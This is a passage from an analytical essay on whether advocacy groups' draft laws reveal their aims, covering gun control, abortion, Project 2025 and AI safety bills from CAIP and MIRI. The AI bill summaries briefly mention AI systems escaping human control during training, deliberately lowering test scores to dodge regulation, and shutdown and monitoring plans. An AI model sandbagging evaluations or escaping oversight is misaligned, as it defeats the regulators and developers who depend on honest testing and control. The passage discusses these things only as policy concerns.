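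Brady II contained neither idea, although it set only minimum conditions for a licence and did not stop states from adding a test of need. Sarah Brady's remark is fairly strong evidence, since she chaired the group and made it six months before the bill appeared. Shields's remark is weaker evidence because it was 18 years old by then and the Brady Campaign later denied that it wanted to confiscate handguns.

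The Volokh post's reply is that the group had broken its word before. Shields wrote in 1981 that the group did not propose further controls on rifles and shotguns, yet the arsenal licence covered both. That is a good reason to distrust the group's assurances about what it would never ask for, but it doesn't show that the group had secretly kept to the 1976 plan, because its aims may have changed.

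Brady II also had much less support than the Brady Act. The Senate passed the Brady Act by 63 votes to 36, while Brady II had seven sponsors there. A related House bill, described in ProPublica's *H.R.4300*, had 13 cosponsors, all Democrats. Some of the other senators who voted for background checks may also have favored licensing, but their votes are not evidence that they did.

Congress never passed Brady II. According to the Volokh post, Congress had not held a hearing on the bill by November 1994, when Republicans won control of both chambers. Senator Bill Bradley introduced a nearly identical version, the *Handgun Control and Violence Prevention Act of 1995*, which also failed. Jacobs and Potter (1998) argued in *Comprehensive Handgun Licensing & Registration* that Brady II would by then have been unconstitutional anyway. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court had ruled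 that Congress could not make local officials carry out the Brady Act's background checks, and Brady II would have required states to set up entire licensing systems.

Some of what the group had won did not last. The Brady Act's waiting period ended in 1998 as planned, and the 1994 federal assault weapons ban expired in 2004. The Supreme Court's 2008 decision on the handgun law in Washington, D.C., then ruled out any ban like Shields's. Licensing has done better in some states. Maryland, for example, has required a licence, fingerprints and a training course for most handgun buyers since 2013.

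### The anti-abortion movement

*Roe v. Wade*, the Supreme Court's 1973 decision, prevented states from banning abortion before a fetus could survive outside the womb. Anti-abortion groups responded by drafting bills that tested how much the courts would allow. Americans United for Life, a legal group, offers state legislators a collection of model bills, including some that set strict building and staffing rules for clinics. National Right to Life, a federation of state groups, promoted a ban from 20 weeks after fertilisation, arguing that a fetus can feel pain by then. Alliance Defending Freedom, a conservative Christian legal organisation, wrote the model for a 2018 Mississippi law that banned most abortions after 15 weeks.

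Supporters of abortion rights said that all these bills were meant to overturn *Roe* and then ban abortion. The bills' defenders often gave narrower reasons. Texas, for instance, said that its 2013 law, which resembled model bills from Americans United for Life, protected women's health. The Supreme Court struck down the law's main provisions in 2016 because they closed clinics while providing little medical benefit.

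But the organisations were open about wanting more. National Right to Life's *The State of Abortion in the United States* (2022) describes the group as having worked since 1968 to protect "innocent human life from abortion". A reader could have learned more about a clinic bill's aim from the name of the group behind it than from the bill's text.

The Mississippi law is a successful example of a test-case bill. It clearly conflicted with *Roe*, a clinic sued, and the lower courts blocked it. When Mississippi asked the Supreme Court to hear the case in 2020, its lawyers wrote that the Court could rule for the state without overturning *Roe*. In 2021, after the Court agreed to take the case, they asked it to overturn *Roe*. The Court did so in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* on 24 June 2022.

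More than a dozen states, including Mississippi, soon banned abortion at almost every stage of pregnancy. Mississippi's 15-week limit became irrelevant within weeks, because its legislature had passed a near-total ban in 2007 that would take effect if the Court overturned *Roe*. Opponents who said the state would not stop at a 15-week limit could have cited that law.

They were less accurate in also claiming that a movement that calls abortion killing would want to prosecute women who have abortions. Some activists did want this. In May 2022, shortly after a draft of the *Dobbs* decision leaked, the Louisiana House was due to vote on a bill that would have allowed prosecutors to charge these women with murder. Decision Magazine reports that anti-abortion leaders deliberately published an open letter against such laws on 12 May, the day of the vote. Leaders of 76 organisations signed it, according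 to Christian Headlines.

The letter said that any measure to criminalise or punish women "is not pro-life". Its signatories included National Right to Life, Americans United for Life, Susan B. Anthony List and the US Conference of Catholic Bishops (CNN, 2022). McCammon (2022), reporting for National Public Radio, described a split in which some activists hoped state laws would hold women criminally responsible if *Roe* fell. The Louisiana sponsor withdrew the bill.

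The letter was convenient, because *Roe* was about to fall and the threat of prison for women would have helped the other side. Laura Echevarria, a spokesperson for National Right to Life, told Catholic News Agency that the letter was partly a response to the rhetoric of abortion rights activists and to bills like Louisiana's, but that the policy itself was long-standing. The record supports this. When Donald Trump said in 2016 that women who had illegal abortions should face some form of punishment, anti-abortion groups objected and Trump retracted the remark the same day.

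The groups also kept to the position after *Dobbs*, when states could set their own abortion laws. National Right to Life (2023) restated that it rejects criminal penalties for women. Christopher Dodson (2025), representing North Dakota's two Catholic dioceses, cited the letter in testimony on a state bill that would have exposed women to prosecution. Almost all the state bans exempt the woman and punish whoever performs the abortion. A group risks more by opposing an ally's bill than by publishing a disclaimer, so this is good evidence that most of the large organisations meant what they wrote.

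The Louisiana bill was therefore a poor guide to what those organisations wanted, and treating it as one is the fallacy of composition. The bill's own supporters, who have not given up, did want what it proposed.

The movement has won less than its most ambitious members hoped. Congress has not passed a national abortion ban, and voters in several states, including conservative Kansas, have rejected attempts to remove abortion rights from their constitutions.

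### Project 2025

Project 2025 was the Heritage Foundation's plan for the next conservative president. Its main text, a book of about 900 pages called *Mandate for Leadership*, came out in April 2023. The book is a list of recommendations rather than a bill, and a president can carry out many of them without a vote in Congress. Heritage has published versions of it since 1981. The Claremont Review of Books notes that Heritage tried to make this edition the work of the whole conservative movement, not only its own staff.

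Democrats presented the book as Donald Trump's programme. In the September 2024 presidential debate, Kamala Harris called it "a detailed and dangerous plan" that Trump intended to carry out. Trump denied any connection. In a clip replayed by PBS, he described some of the proposals as "seriously extreme" and said, "I don't know anything about it." Chris LaCivita, a senior campaign adviser, said the project's organisers would love to choose the campaign's issues, "but they don't get to do that".

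This denial was hard to believe even then, because 32 of the book's 40 named authors had ties to Trump's administrations or campaigns. Michigan Public's *Trump has rolled out many of the Project 2025 policies* (2026) describes the events that later discredited it. Days after the election, Trump chose Russell Vought, one of the authors, to run the White House budget office. During the autumn 2025 government shutdown, Trump boasted of meeting "Russ Vought, he of PROJECT 2025 Fame". Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, had taken the book literally. All 23 Democratic attorneys general studied it and prepared a legal response to every action they thought it might lead to. Bonta's lawsuits have blocked several policies, including a freeze on federal funding.

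The White House replied that the president was carrying out the agenda he had campaigned on. This reply has some merit. Trump had promised during the campaign to close the Department of Education, for example, so a critic could have predicted the attempt without reading the book. Tevi Troy, a presidential historian and former aide to George W. Bush, told the broadcaster that Project 2025 was "largely standard conservative fare". He thought it resembled what think tanks of both parties write for incoming presidents, and that Trump made it more controversial by disowning it.

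Several organisations have counted how much of the book the administration has carried out.

| Who counted | Date of the data | Result | What they counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Progressive Reform | April 2025 | 28% of more than 530 | Domestic executive actions begun or completed |
| Center for Progressive Reform | 1 October 2025 | 251 of 532 (47%) | The same |
| Center for Progressive Reform | January 2026 | 283 of 532 (53%) | The same |
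| Project 2025 Tracker | February 2025 | At least 70 of nearly 300 | Completed objectives |
| Project 2025 Tracker | August 2025 | 115 of 317 (36%) | Completed objectives |
| Project 2025 Tracker | August 2026 | 141 of 321 (44%) | Completed objectives |
| Heritage Foundation | June 2026 | 53% | Not stated |

The Center for Progressive Reform, which opposes Project 2025, compiled the *Project 2025 Executive Action Tracker* with the group Governing for Impact. The tracker lists recommendations for 20 federal agencies, with a focus on domestic policy. Researchers search executive orders, regulations and press releases for matching steps. *One Year of Project 2025* makes clear that the 53% figure includes everything the administration has started, so a proposed rule that a court later blocks would still count. The Center concedes that rigorous monitoring is "far from straightforward".

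The Project 2025 Tracker is a volunteer website with a shorter list, which began with nearly 300 measurable objectives taken from the book (KeepTrack, 2025, *Project 2025 tracker is now live*). Its headline percentage is higher than its share of completed objectives. *Project 2025 is on its way to achieving most of its goals* (Texas Metro News) worked out the apparent formula, which gives half credit for objectives in progress. With 116 of 317 objectives completed and 63 in progress, the result is (116 + 31.5) / 317, or about 47%. The same formula gives 55% for August 2026.

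News reports have mixed up the two figures. In August 2025, Baio's *Trump is nearly halfway through Project 2025 agenda* reported that about 115 of 317 objectives had become a reality and gave the share as 46%, but the correct share is 36%.

The tracker also lists some unfinished goals as completed. Its volunteers marked the repeal of the Corporate Transparency Act as done because the Treasury had stopped collecting the data that the act requires, although only Congress can repeal an act. They marked the weakening of federal unions as done while the case was still in court. On other goals, the administration went further than the book proposed. The book recommended a system for updating the government's 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, but the Environmental Protection Agency revoked the finding.

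The American Institute of Physics noticed the same thing in science policy. The book proposed to "reshape" a federal programme that coordinates climate research, but the administration cut off all the programme's funding. In other cases the administration directly contradicted the book. A percentage hides these differences, because an objective that the administration exceeded counts the same as one it barely met.

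Heritage's own figure comes from a fundraising email, which Bloomberg Law's *Over Half of Project 2025 Now in Place, Heritage Foundation Says* (2026) reported on 23 June. Bloomberg Law noted that it agrees with the Center's figure of 53%. The agreement gives only limited support to either figure, because the Center's was five months older and included actions that had only begun, and Heritage did not explain how it calculated its own. Both organisations also had a reason to prefer a high figure, since Heritage was asking donors to pay for more success and the Center was warning the public about that success.

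A better test of Harris's claim would compare these rates with how much of such books administrations usually adopt. Heritage has said that Trump's first administration embraced nearly 64% of the 2016 edition within a year. If that figure is roughly right, the adoption of half the 2023 edition is about what a well-informed reader should have expected, whatever Trump said about it.

The Democrats were right about the direction of Trump's second term and largely right about who would run it. They were less accurate when they treated every proposal in the book as a promise. Trump had not endorsed its proposal to stop the mailing of abortion pills, for instance, and the administration had not acted on it by the autumn of 2025. But Heritage's June email called for work to "implement all of Heritage's policy recommendations", and Axios' *Project 2025 architects lay out 2026 policy vision* (2025)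 reports that Heritage had already published a further set of priorities. Political Wire's *How Trump Is Turning Project 2025 Into Policy* (2026) quotes a report from November 2026 that the project's architects were calling it a success.

### How the four readings compare

| Case | Direction | Extent | Who held the aim | Whether it would succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Saloon League | Right | Right | Right about the League, unproven about local option voters | Right, until repeal in 1933 |
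| Handgun Control, Inc. | Right | Right about licensing, unproven about a handgun ban | Right about the group, unproven about most supporters of the Brady Act | Wrong in Congress, partly right in some states |
| Anti-abortion movement | Right | Right about near-total bans, wrong about punishing women | Right about *Roe*, wrong to ascribe a minority's bill to the main groups | Right about *Roe*, wrong so far about a national ban |
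| Project 2025 | Right | Partly right | Right about Heritage, largely right about the administration | Right about roughly half |

The opponents were right about direction every time, but this was the easiest question. In each case they had evidence from outside the draft, and it was often better than the draft itself. The League's motto and National Right to Life's name showed their aims, and a year before the Brady bill passed, Handgun Control announced that it would go beyond the bill.

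People who judged these movements by their drafts made their worst mistakes when they assumed that the most extreme text they could find represented the whole movement. The Louisiana murder bill and Shields's 1976 interview were both genuine, but the bill came from a faction that the large organisations opposed, and the interview came from a former chair whose successors denied sharing his aim.

Some denials were also more reliable than others. Trump gave up nothing by making his, and it lasted until the election. The anti-abortion groups' letter proved reliable because they kept opposing bills to punish women for having abortions even when they no longer needed to.

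These four cases were chosen rather than sampled, and the choice favours the opponents, because people remember a warning that came true and forget most of those that did not. Suppose opponents call 100 modest bills the first step in a larger plan and are right about 20 of them. If people still remember 15 of the correct warnings and 8 of the 80 mistaken ones, then 65% of the warnings they remember (15 of 23) were correct. Anyone who judged by famous examples would think such warnings more than three times as reliable as they are.

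The forgotten cases are also harder to find, because the predicted demand never came. Opponents of same-sex marriage warned for years that its supporters would demand legal polygamy next. Freedom to Marry, the national group that led the campaign, closed within a year of its 2015 Supreme Court victory.

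## The AI safety drafts and their stated purposes

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) began in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had worked in politics. It released the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act (RAAIA) in April 2024 and a revised bill, the Responsible AI Act (RAIA), a year later. Jason Green-Lowe, a lawyer who was CAIP's legislative director and then its executive director, was responsible for writing and editing both. CAIP explained its plans several times between 2023 and 2025, so readers can compare the explanations with the bills and with one another.

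### What the 2024 bill contained

RAAIA would have created a federal agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, to decide who could build and release the most capable AI systems. The president would appoint its administrator with Senate approval. According to *RTFB*, Zvi Mowshowitz's section-by-section review of the bill (thezvi, 2024), senior officials could not own shares in AI companies or have worked for a leading developer in the previous three years, and they could not lobby for three years after leaving. To attract engineers, the agency could hire faster than usual and pay 150% of normal base pay in many posts. The fines and fees it collected would fund it, according to Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*, an article attacking the bill.

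The bill sorted AI systems into four tiers.

| Tier | Which systems | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| Low concern | At first, those trained with fewer than 10²⁴ operations | None |
| Medium concern | Those trained with at least 10²⁴ operations that have a small chance of acquiring a dangerous capability | Register the training plan in advance and test the system every month |
| High concern | Those with a capability that could pose major security risks, or at or near the frontier | Obtain permits |
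| Extremely high concern | The agency would define them within 12 months | Meet deployment requirements that the agency would write within 30 months |

The operations are the arithmetic steps a computer performs while training a system. A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, by the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in its training data, and then by six. Llama 2, an open model that Meta released in 2023, had up to 70 billion parameters and learned from 2 trillion tokens:

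6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²³

Llama 2 would therefore have fallen just below the threshold for the medium tier. OpenAI's GPT-4, from the same year, was well above that threshold by outside estimates. If a medium-concern system scored 80% on any of several tests named in the bill, its developer would have to stop training and report it as high-concern.

Mowshowitz thought 10²⁴ was too low. A comment on CAIP's 2023 launch announcement gives one reason for choosing a low number. If better methods double what developers can achieve with the same computing power every year, then in ten years 10²⁴ operations will do what about 10²⁷ do today, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A fixed limit that still catches dangerous systems in ten years must therefore cover many harmless ones now. RAAIA handled this problem by requiring little of medium-concern developers and having the agency review the thresholds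 for high-concern systems every year.

A high-concern system needed separate permits for hardware, training, model weights and deployment. Weights are the parameter values that training produces, and anyone with them can run a copy of the model. The hardware permit covered only one collection of machines, the training permit one system with the features listed in the application, the weights permit one set of weights, and the deployment permit one version offered to a particular group of users. A developer that made a substantial change would have to apply again. Existing systems were exempt.

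Under the bill, developers of specialised tools could use a fast-track form of less than two pages. The bill's examples of such tools included self-driving cars, fraud detection, search engines and weather forecasting. Reason cites weather forecasting to show how much the agency would govern, without mentioning that it was on the fast-track list.

For other applications, three "AI judges", who would be human, would normally have 60 days to decide. The agency would pick them at random and give them private technical experts. The judges would score each application against a list of considerations, and an applicant who lost could appeal to a board and then to the courts. A developer seeking a training permit would have to predict what the system could do, explain why that was safe, and plan what to do if the prediction was wrong, which might mean halting. It would also need safeguards against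 the system escaping during training. To deploy the system, the developer would need evidence that it was "robustly aligned", meaning that it reliably acted as intended, and a plan to monitor it and shut it down. The judges would also consider whether the system could help someone make a bioweapon, copy itself or speed up AI research.

The bill set no passing score and let the judges consider the applicant's reputation, so a developer could spend heavily on a system without knowing whether it would get a permit. The treatment of open models was just as hard to predict. RAAIA required the agency to weigh the benefits of publishing a model's weights against the risks, and it ruled out automatic decisions. But once the weights are public, their developer cannot trace every user, prevent modifications or withdraw the model. Mowshowitz concludes that, despite the bill's promises about fairness,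 an open high-concern model would fail most of the tests for deployment.

### Penalties and emergency powers

RAAIA would have made developers liable for harm even if they had not been careless, with an exception for genuine errors. Private parties and the government could sue, courts could award punitive damages, and a victim could recover the full amount from any company that had contributed to the harm. A developer could not defend itself by saying that its model was open source or that nobody could have foreseen its misbehaviour.

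The bill's felonies, which carried prison terms of 10 to 25 years, included defying an emergency order, training a system after the agency had refused a permit, knowingly breaking a permit's conditions, and knowingly lying in an application. Misdemeanours carried six months to a year and included using or improving a frontier model without a permit and deliberately lowering a system's test scores to escape regulation. A developer that applied for a permit and ignored a refusal would therefore face a longer sentence than one that never applied. Mowshowitz disliked the incentive this created, though he thought long sentences reasonable for people who knowingly trained an extremely dangerous model against the rules.

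Reason reports that RAAIA would have set up a registry of high-performance AI chips and made it a crime to buy, sell, give away or transport even one without the required form. Agency officials who wilfully refused to perform their duties under the act could also have been prosecuted.

The president and the administrator could both use the emergency powers. The president could declare an emergency for up to a year over a national security risk from AI, and only Congress could extend it. The government could then suspend permits, seize model weights, restrict access to hardware or order a general moratorium on frontier AI. The administrator could also act without the president and, according to Reason, shut down the entire frontier AI industry for six months. After a presidential declaration, the administrator could also seize and destroy hardware and software, and have guards remove people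 from buildings.

Several clauses protected the agency from Congress and the courts. The administrator could skip the usual 60-day wait before a major rule takes effect. Federal law bars an agency from reissuing a rule in substantially the same form after Congress rejects it, but RAAIA would count a rule as different if one important threshold or consequence had changed by 20%. A judge could weaken a stricter safety definition only with clear and convincing evidence that doing so posed no major security risk or that the administrator had exceeded the agency's authority. A commenter on *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived*, a forum copy of Mowshowitz's review, described the result as a one-way ratchet, because the agency could tighten the permit rules freely but had to justify loosening them.

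The severability clause was also unusual. In it, CAIP warned that "even a short interruption" in enforcement could allow catastrophic harm, and asked courts to rewrite an unconstitutional provision instead of striking it down. Severability clauses can be a sign of a test-case bill, but CAIP announced no plan to overturn a precedent. The clause reads more like an attempt to protect a working law from lawsuits.

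These clauses matter only if a legislature passes the bill and someone resists it. A group that wanted only publicity would have little reason to set officials' salaries or a deadline for permit decisions. These details suggest that the drafters had thought seriously about how the law would operate. The bill was still not ready to enact. One clause refers to the emergency powers in section 11, but those powers are in section 16, and section 11 covers appeals. A legislature's own lawyers would normally catch a mistake like that before a sponsor introduced the bill.

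### How the 2025 bill differed

By April 2025, when CAIP released RAIA, Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress and the presidency. Green-Lowe called the new version "more Republican-friendly" because it relied more on private auditors and less on bureaucracy.

RAIA would require a frontier developer to hire an independent auditor before releasing a system, to check whether its safeguards were good enough to prevent a catastrophe. A smaller agency, the Frontier AI Administration, would review the audit and could demand more safeguards or refuse a deployment permit.

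Some developers already hired outside evaluators voluntarily. Green-Lowe argued that these evaluators had little bargaining power because a company could limit their access, rush them, or have them test an early version less capable than the one it planned to sell. If the company could not release its system without a satisfactory audit, it would have to cooperate. The agency would also check on the auditors, whose clients would be paying them.

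RAIA covered far fewer developers than RAAIA. It exempted those that spent less than $1 billion on training and those that made narrow systems with limited uses, according to Center for AI Policy (2025). If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, reaching RAAIA's threshold of 10²⁴ operations would take about 700,000 chip-hours and cost about $1.4 million. The new figure is roughly 700 times higher. This comparison overstates the change somewhat, since a system that passed the old threshold needed monthly tests and not necessarily a permit. CAIP's early plans had been stricter still. Commenters on its 2023 launch post criticised a draft that would have required a licence for any model that scored 70% on a standard test of general knowledge or had trained on more than a trillion tokens. CAIP replied that probably no existing model could cause a catastrophe,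 but that the definition had to be wide enough to include any that might.

The rules on chips also became lighter. RAIA replaced a registry of individual chips with a reporting requirement for wholesalers that sold at least 100 specialised chips in a quarter. Operators of the largest data centres would have to meet minimum security standards and know who their customers were. Groups of people harmed by AI could sue only if they had suffered at least $1 billion in tangible damage.

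RAIA kept emergency powers but provided compensation for innocent parties. The 2024 press release listed civil and criminal liability among the bill's key provisions, while the 2025 release described only a standard of care and liability for damage. CAIP changed what it advertised, though the penalties in the full text may not have changed.

The revision helps separate CAIP's settled goals from its provisional ones. The group gave up much of the bureaucracy and exempted all but the largest developers. It kept a new federal agency, monitoring of chips, liability for harm, emergency powers and, above all, the government's right to refuse a company permission to deploy a frontier system. That right had been part of CAIP's plans since 2023, so it was probably a settled goal. There is much weaker evidence that details such as the chip registry, which lasted one year, were settled goals.

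Like CAIP's RAIA, a 2026 House proposal combines private checks with public powers. The government would license private verifiers and issue emergency orders, according to *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office.

### What CAIP said before and after the criticism

CAIP first publicly explained its purpose in its launch announcement in autumn 2023 (Center for AI Policy, 2023). It contrasted itself with organisations that were doing research and building credibility for later. CAIP wanted "significant, shippable policy now", and hoped to pass a law during the policy window that had opened that year. Its proposed legislation would license frontier AI development. It was also raising money and hiring a director of government affairs to get its policies passed. At this stage, CAIP plainly wanted Congress to enact licensing soon.

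The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) also said early on, on a page dated 11 March 2024, that it hoped congressional offices would use "part or all" of the bill's text, and it offered to help adapt it (*Responsible Advanced AI Act*, 2024). This was four weeks before the press release that brought the bill to critics' attention, so the offer cannot have been an excuse invented in response to them. The same page connected the bill to one part of an action plan by Gladstone AI, a company that had consulted more than 45 government offices, non-profits and AI laboratories. CAIP added that it did not necessarily agree with every suggestion in the plan.

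The Center for AI Policy's press release of 9 April, *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), was more forceful. In it, Green-Lowe argued that federal legislation "must be passed" to monitor frontier AI, and that the government must be ready to intervene quickly in an emergency. The Center also promised to work with others on effective legislation.

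The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) repeated the "part or all" invitation when it posted RAIA in April 2025. Two statements on another of its 2025 pages seem to conflict. CAIP described the bill as "something like the minimum set of policies" that would give humanity a reasonable chance of survival, but it also welcomed compromise bills, or bills based on one small portion of the text, with or without CAIP's name. Offices that found RAIA unsuitable could look at three "bite-sized" policies instead.

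The two statements are compatible if CAIP thought that each part would help but only the whole package would be enough. They are harder to reconcile with the idea that the package was an opening bid. A negotiator might well call an inflated demand a minimum, but would not usually advertise three smaller alternatives on the same page.

Green-Lowe gave the fullest explanation in May 2025, in an appeal for donations to keep CAIP open. He described RAIA as a "proof of concept" that showed what a comprehensive AI safety bill could look like and gave legislators something specific to discuss and improve. He thought its policies were as intense as CAIP could make them while Congress still listened. When CAIP talked to congressional staff about banning or pausing research on superintelligence, it usually got "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting", but talking about mandatory audits led to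 further invitations.

He wrote, "We're not advocating for a pause on AI development", but he wanted the government to be able to impose one. The government had no list of the country's data centres and too few experts to decide which models to stop, so he thought enforcing a moratorium would take at least several months of preparation. RAIA would start collecting the data and hiring the experts in advance.

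He did not expect Congress to pass the bill in any particular year. He wanted to make its policies "comfortable, serious, and well-understood", so that a plan would be available when Congress wanted one. That might happen after a mass movement had grown, or after a disaster. His examples were the PATRIOT Act after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Dodd-Frank Act after the financial crisis, and the welfare payments during the 2020 pandemic. He believed AI safety advocates had wasted one opportunity in spring 2023, when Congress was alarmed about AI but they had neither a concrete policy nor the political contacts to promote it.

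### Which statements point to an aim

Each of these statements answers a different question, and several of them support the critics more than CAIP's friends might expect.

CAIP's invitation to use part of the bill shows that it did not insist on its own wording or on getting everything at once. It does not show that CAIP would have been unhappy with the whole bill, and the press release that followed suggests it would have been happy with it. The phrase "proof of concept" is even weaker evidence of what CAIP wanted, since an engineer may build one to show that a machine she wants is possible, or simply to start a discussion.

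Green-Lowe's remark about intensity is more informative. Like an author facing a take-it-or-leave-it vote, CAIP may have wanted something stricter than it wrote, though its constraint was the patience of congressional staff. Green-Lowe confirmed this in the same passage, writing that a global moratorium on superintelligence research would probably protect people better than audits if governments could enact and enforce it. CAIP did not campaign for a moratorium because it saw no way to help bring one about.

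So RAIA probably asked for less than its main author would ideally have liked, which weakens the defense that the draft was an exaggerated opening bid. This only partly supports the critics, because the stricter policy Green-Lowe had in mind was a worldwide moratorium that governments could enforce. He did not say that he wanted more prison terms or a more powerful American agency. His remark was about the 2025 bill, not the earlier RAAIA, which CAIP had written for a different Congress and by 2025 judged too bureaucratic for its audience.

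His denial that CAIP advocated a pause is credible as a description of what it demanded, since neither bill would have stopped AI development when it took effect. But both would have made a pause easier. RAAIA would have let the president order a general moratorium, and Green-Lowe presented RAIA's data collection as an advantage for people who favoured one. Opponents who feared a pause therefore had a good reason to object to the bills, even if they believed him.

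Green-Lowe hoped the bill would be ready for a crisis that might persuade Congress to pass it. The emergency powers inside the bill were for a different kind of crisis, in which a dangerous system appeared after the law was in force. He wanted audits and permits immediately, but thought Congress might not require them without a disaster. He wanted seizures and shutdowns only if an AI system was causing catastrophic harm or escaping human control. A critic could fairly say that CAIP wanted a permit system and wanted the government to have the power to seize model weights, but not that it wanted the government to seize them in normal times.

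CAIP's 2023 announcement stressed acting at once, and its April 2024 release did not describe RAAIA as a plan for a future crisis. CAIP gave that explanation thirteen months after critics first attacked the bill, in a post meant to persuade donors that a bill with little immediate chance of passing was still worth paying for. Earlier, in the discussion under *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived*, a supporter guessing at CAIP's strategy had argued that it would have "a serious bill ready to go" if disaster struck, and that a watered-down bill would have made CAIP like any other lobbying group.

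Another possibility is that CAIP's purpose changed. The chance it had hoped to use in 2023 passed without a law, and it might sensibly have started preparing for the next opportunity. The 2025 revision fits this explanation, since a reserve plan needs updating. Green-Lowe's description of spring 2023 also fits.

CAIP's behaviour supports the view that it wanted its measures passed and would accept them in pieces. By May 2025 it had held 406 meetings with congressional offices and endorsed about a dozen milder bills. Green-Lowe reports that three offices accepted its edits to their AI bills, such as edits to strengthen a safety office's powers or protect its officials' financial independence. CAIP also submitted fifteen proposals for the annual defence and spending bills. It would have had less reason to do this work if it were keeping RAIA only for a crisis. If it had treated every clause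 as essential, it would hardly have endorsed the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which offered $5 million to develop ways for companies that sell synthetic DNA to check who their customers are.

The evidence indicates that RAAIA was a sincere demand with negotiable details. The draft was aspirational in that CAIP did not expect Congress to adopt it word for word. But CAIP did want its central idea, and said so both before publishing the text and after critics attacked it.

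### Treaties to halt superintelligence

RAAIA applied only to the United States, and some sympathetic readers considered this a serious gap. One commenter on *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived* asked where the diplomacy was, since a dangerous system built in another country could do just as much harm. Green-Lowe later responded to this kind of objection by saying that CAIP supported binding international agreements and thought they would be easier to negotiate if the United States regulated its own companies first. Other authors began with an international agreement.

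An early example is *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023), by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil. Its main provision would ban developing any AI system that needs more than an agreed amount of computing power. It also proposes emergency plans, whistleblower protection and talks on an international agency to enforce the limit. Miotti and Wasil offered it as a template for world leaders. Miotti later co-wrote a longer plan, *A Narrow Path* (2024).

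The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) produced two drafts in 2025. The first was a draft treaty with notes explaining its articles. The second, published in November, was an example agreement by Aaron Scher and colleagues. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would limit the size of training runs, ban research that brought superintelligence closer, and check on one another by tracking AI chips and how they were used. People could keep using existing AI systems that were safe.

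The example agreement is much stricter than either of CAIP's bills. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, the level at which RAAIA would have begun to require monthly tests. A reader who compares only the thresholds would therefore miss the main difference between these two drafts.

MIRI distinguishes between stepping stones, which would be easier to agree on, and proposals that would address the core problem, and says its drafts are the second kind. CAIP wrote the strictest bill it thought congressional staff would discuss, whereas MIRI wrote what it thought would be enough to prevent the danger. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

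MIRI's drafts are therefore better evidence of their authors' main aim than CAIP's are. Readers do not have to guess how much the authors removed to please an audience, and the drafts match what MIRI had been saying for some time. In 2024 it had announced that its objective was "to convince major powers to shut down" frontier AI development, as Reason reported. The exact limits are more provisional, as the label "example agreement" suggests, and negotiators could choose a different number of operations without giving up the halt.

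Governments were unlikely to sign MIRI's agreement when it appeared, so it was aspirational in the same sense as RAAIA. But nobody could reasonably use the common defence that it was only an opening bid for audits or safety reports, because MIRI had said in advance that such measures would not solve the problem.

| Author and draft | Date | Main measures | Declared purpose | Later revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
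| Miotti and Wasil, compute-cap treaty | 2023 | Worldwide ban on AI development above a computing limit | A template for world leaders | Miotti co-wrote a longer plan in 2024 |
| CAIP, RAAIA | April 2024 | Four tiers, four permits, a new agency, liability, prison terms, emergency powers | A text for Congress to use in part or in full | RAIA, April 2025 |
| CAIP, RAIA | April 2025 | Private audits, deployment permits, monitoring of chips, liability, emergency powers | A proof of concept, ready for a crisis, and roughly the minimum needed for safety | None from CAIP |
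| MIRI, annotated draft treaty | 2025 | International halt to the development of superintelligence | To address the core problem, not to serve as a stepping stone | Example agreement, November 2025 |
| MIRI, example agreement | November 2025 | Limits on training and research, checked by tracking chips | The same, and to guide research and policy | The later of MIRI's two 2025 drafts |

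## The claim that the drafts exposed the movement's goals

Neil Chilson heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute and is a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, according to Reason, a libertarian magazine. When CAIP published RAAIA in April 2024, Chilson called it "the most authoritarian piece of tech legislation" of his career. By early July he had expanded this reaction into an article for Reason. According to its subtitle, the proposed bills "reveal the extreme measures E.A.'s AI doomsayers support". E.A. is effective altruism, a movement that began with the idea that donors should do as much good as possible with each dollar.

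### Chilson's argument

The article attacks both RAAIA and California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophes. Scott Wiener, a state senator, wrote SB 1047, and the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, sponsored it. In California, a bill's sponsor is an outside group that backs it.

1. Extremists often publish manifestos, but draft laws show how far they are willing to go.
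2. RAAIA and SB 1047 come from the same faction of effective altruism, which shares funders and organisations.
3. SB 1047 sounds milder than RAAIA, but its vague wording would have a similar effect.
4. The two bills therefore show what the faction wants.

Chilson's conclusion is about "a radical E.A. faction", which is a narrower group than everyone who worries about AI. But he never defines who belongs to it. The faction seems to include CAIP, the Center for AI Safety, MIRI and the people who would staff a Californian regulator, and he writes that "AI doomers" have hundreds of millions of dollars behind them. A faction that large would include much of the AI safety movement.

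The argument depends mostly on the second and third premises. Without the second, RAAIA is evidence about CAIP alone, and without the third, the two bills would suggest that members of the faction disagree.

### Manifestos and draft laws

The first premise has some merit. Someone writing a manifesto can demand government control of AI without deciding who would go to prison or which judge could object, but someone drafting a bill has to decide. For example, one paragraph of RAAIA declares that Congress intends to give the new agency broad authority. A commenter on Mowshowitz's review explained that the paragraph was a response to the major questions doctrine, under which the Supreme Court strikes down some far-reaching regulations because it doubts that Congress meant to allow them. CAIP's drafters knew courts could restrain the agency in this way and wanted to prevent it.

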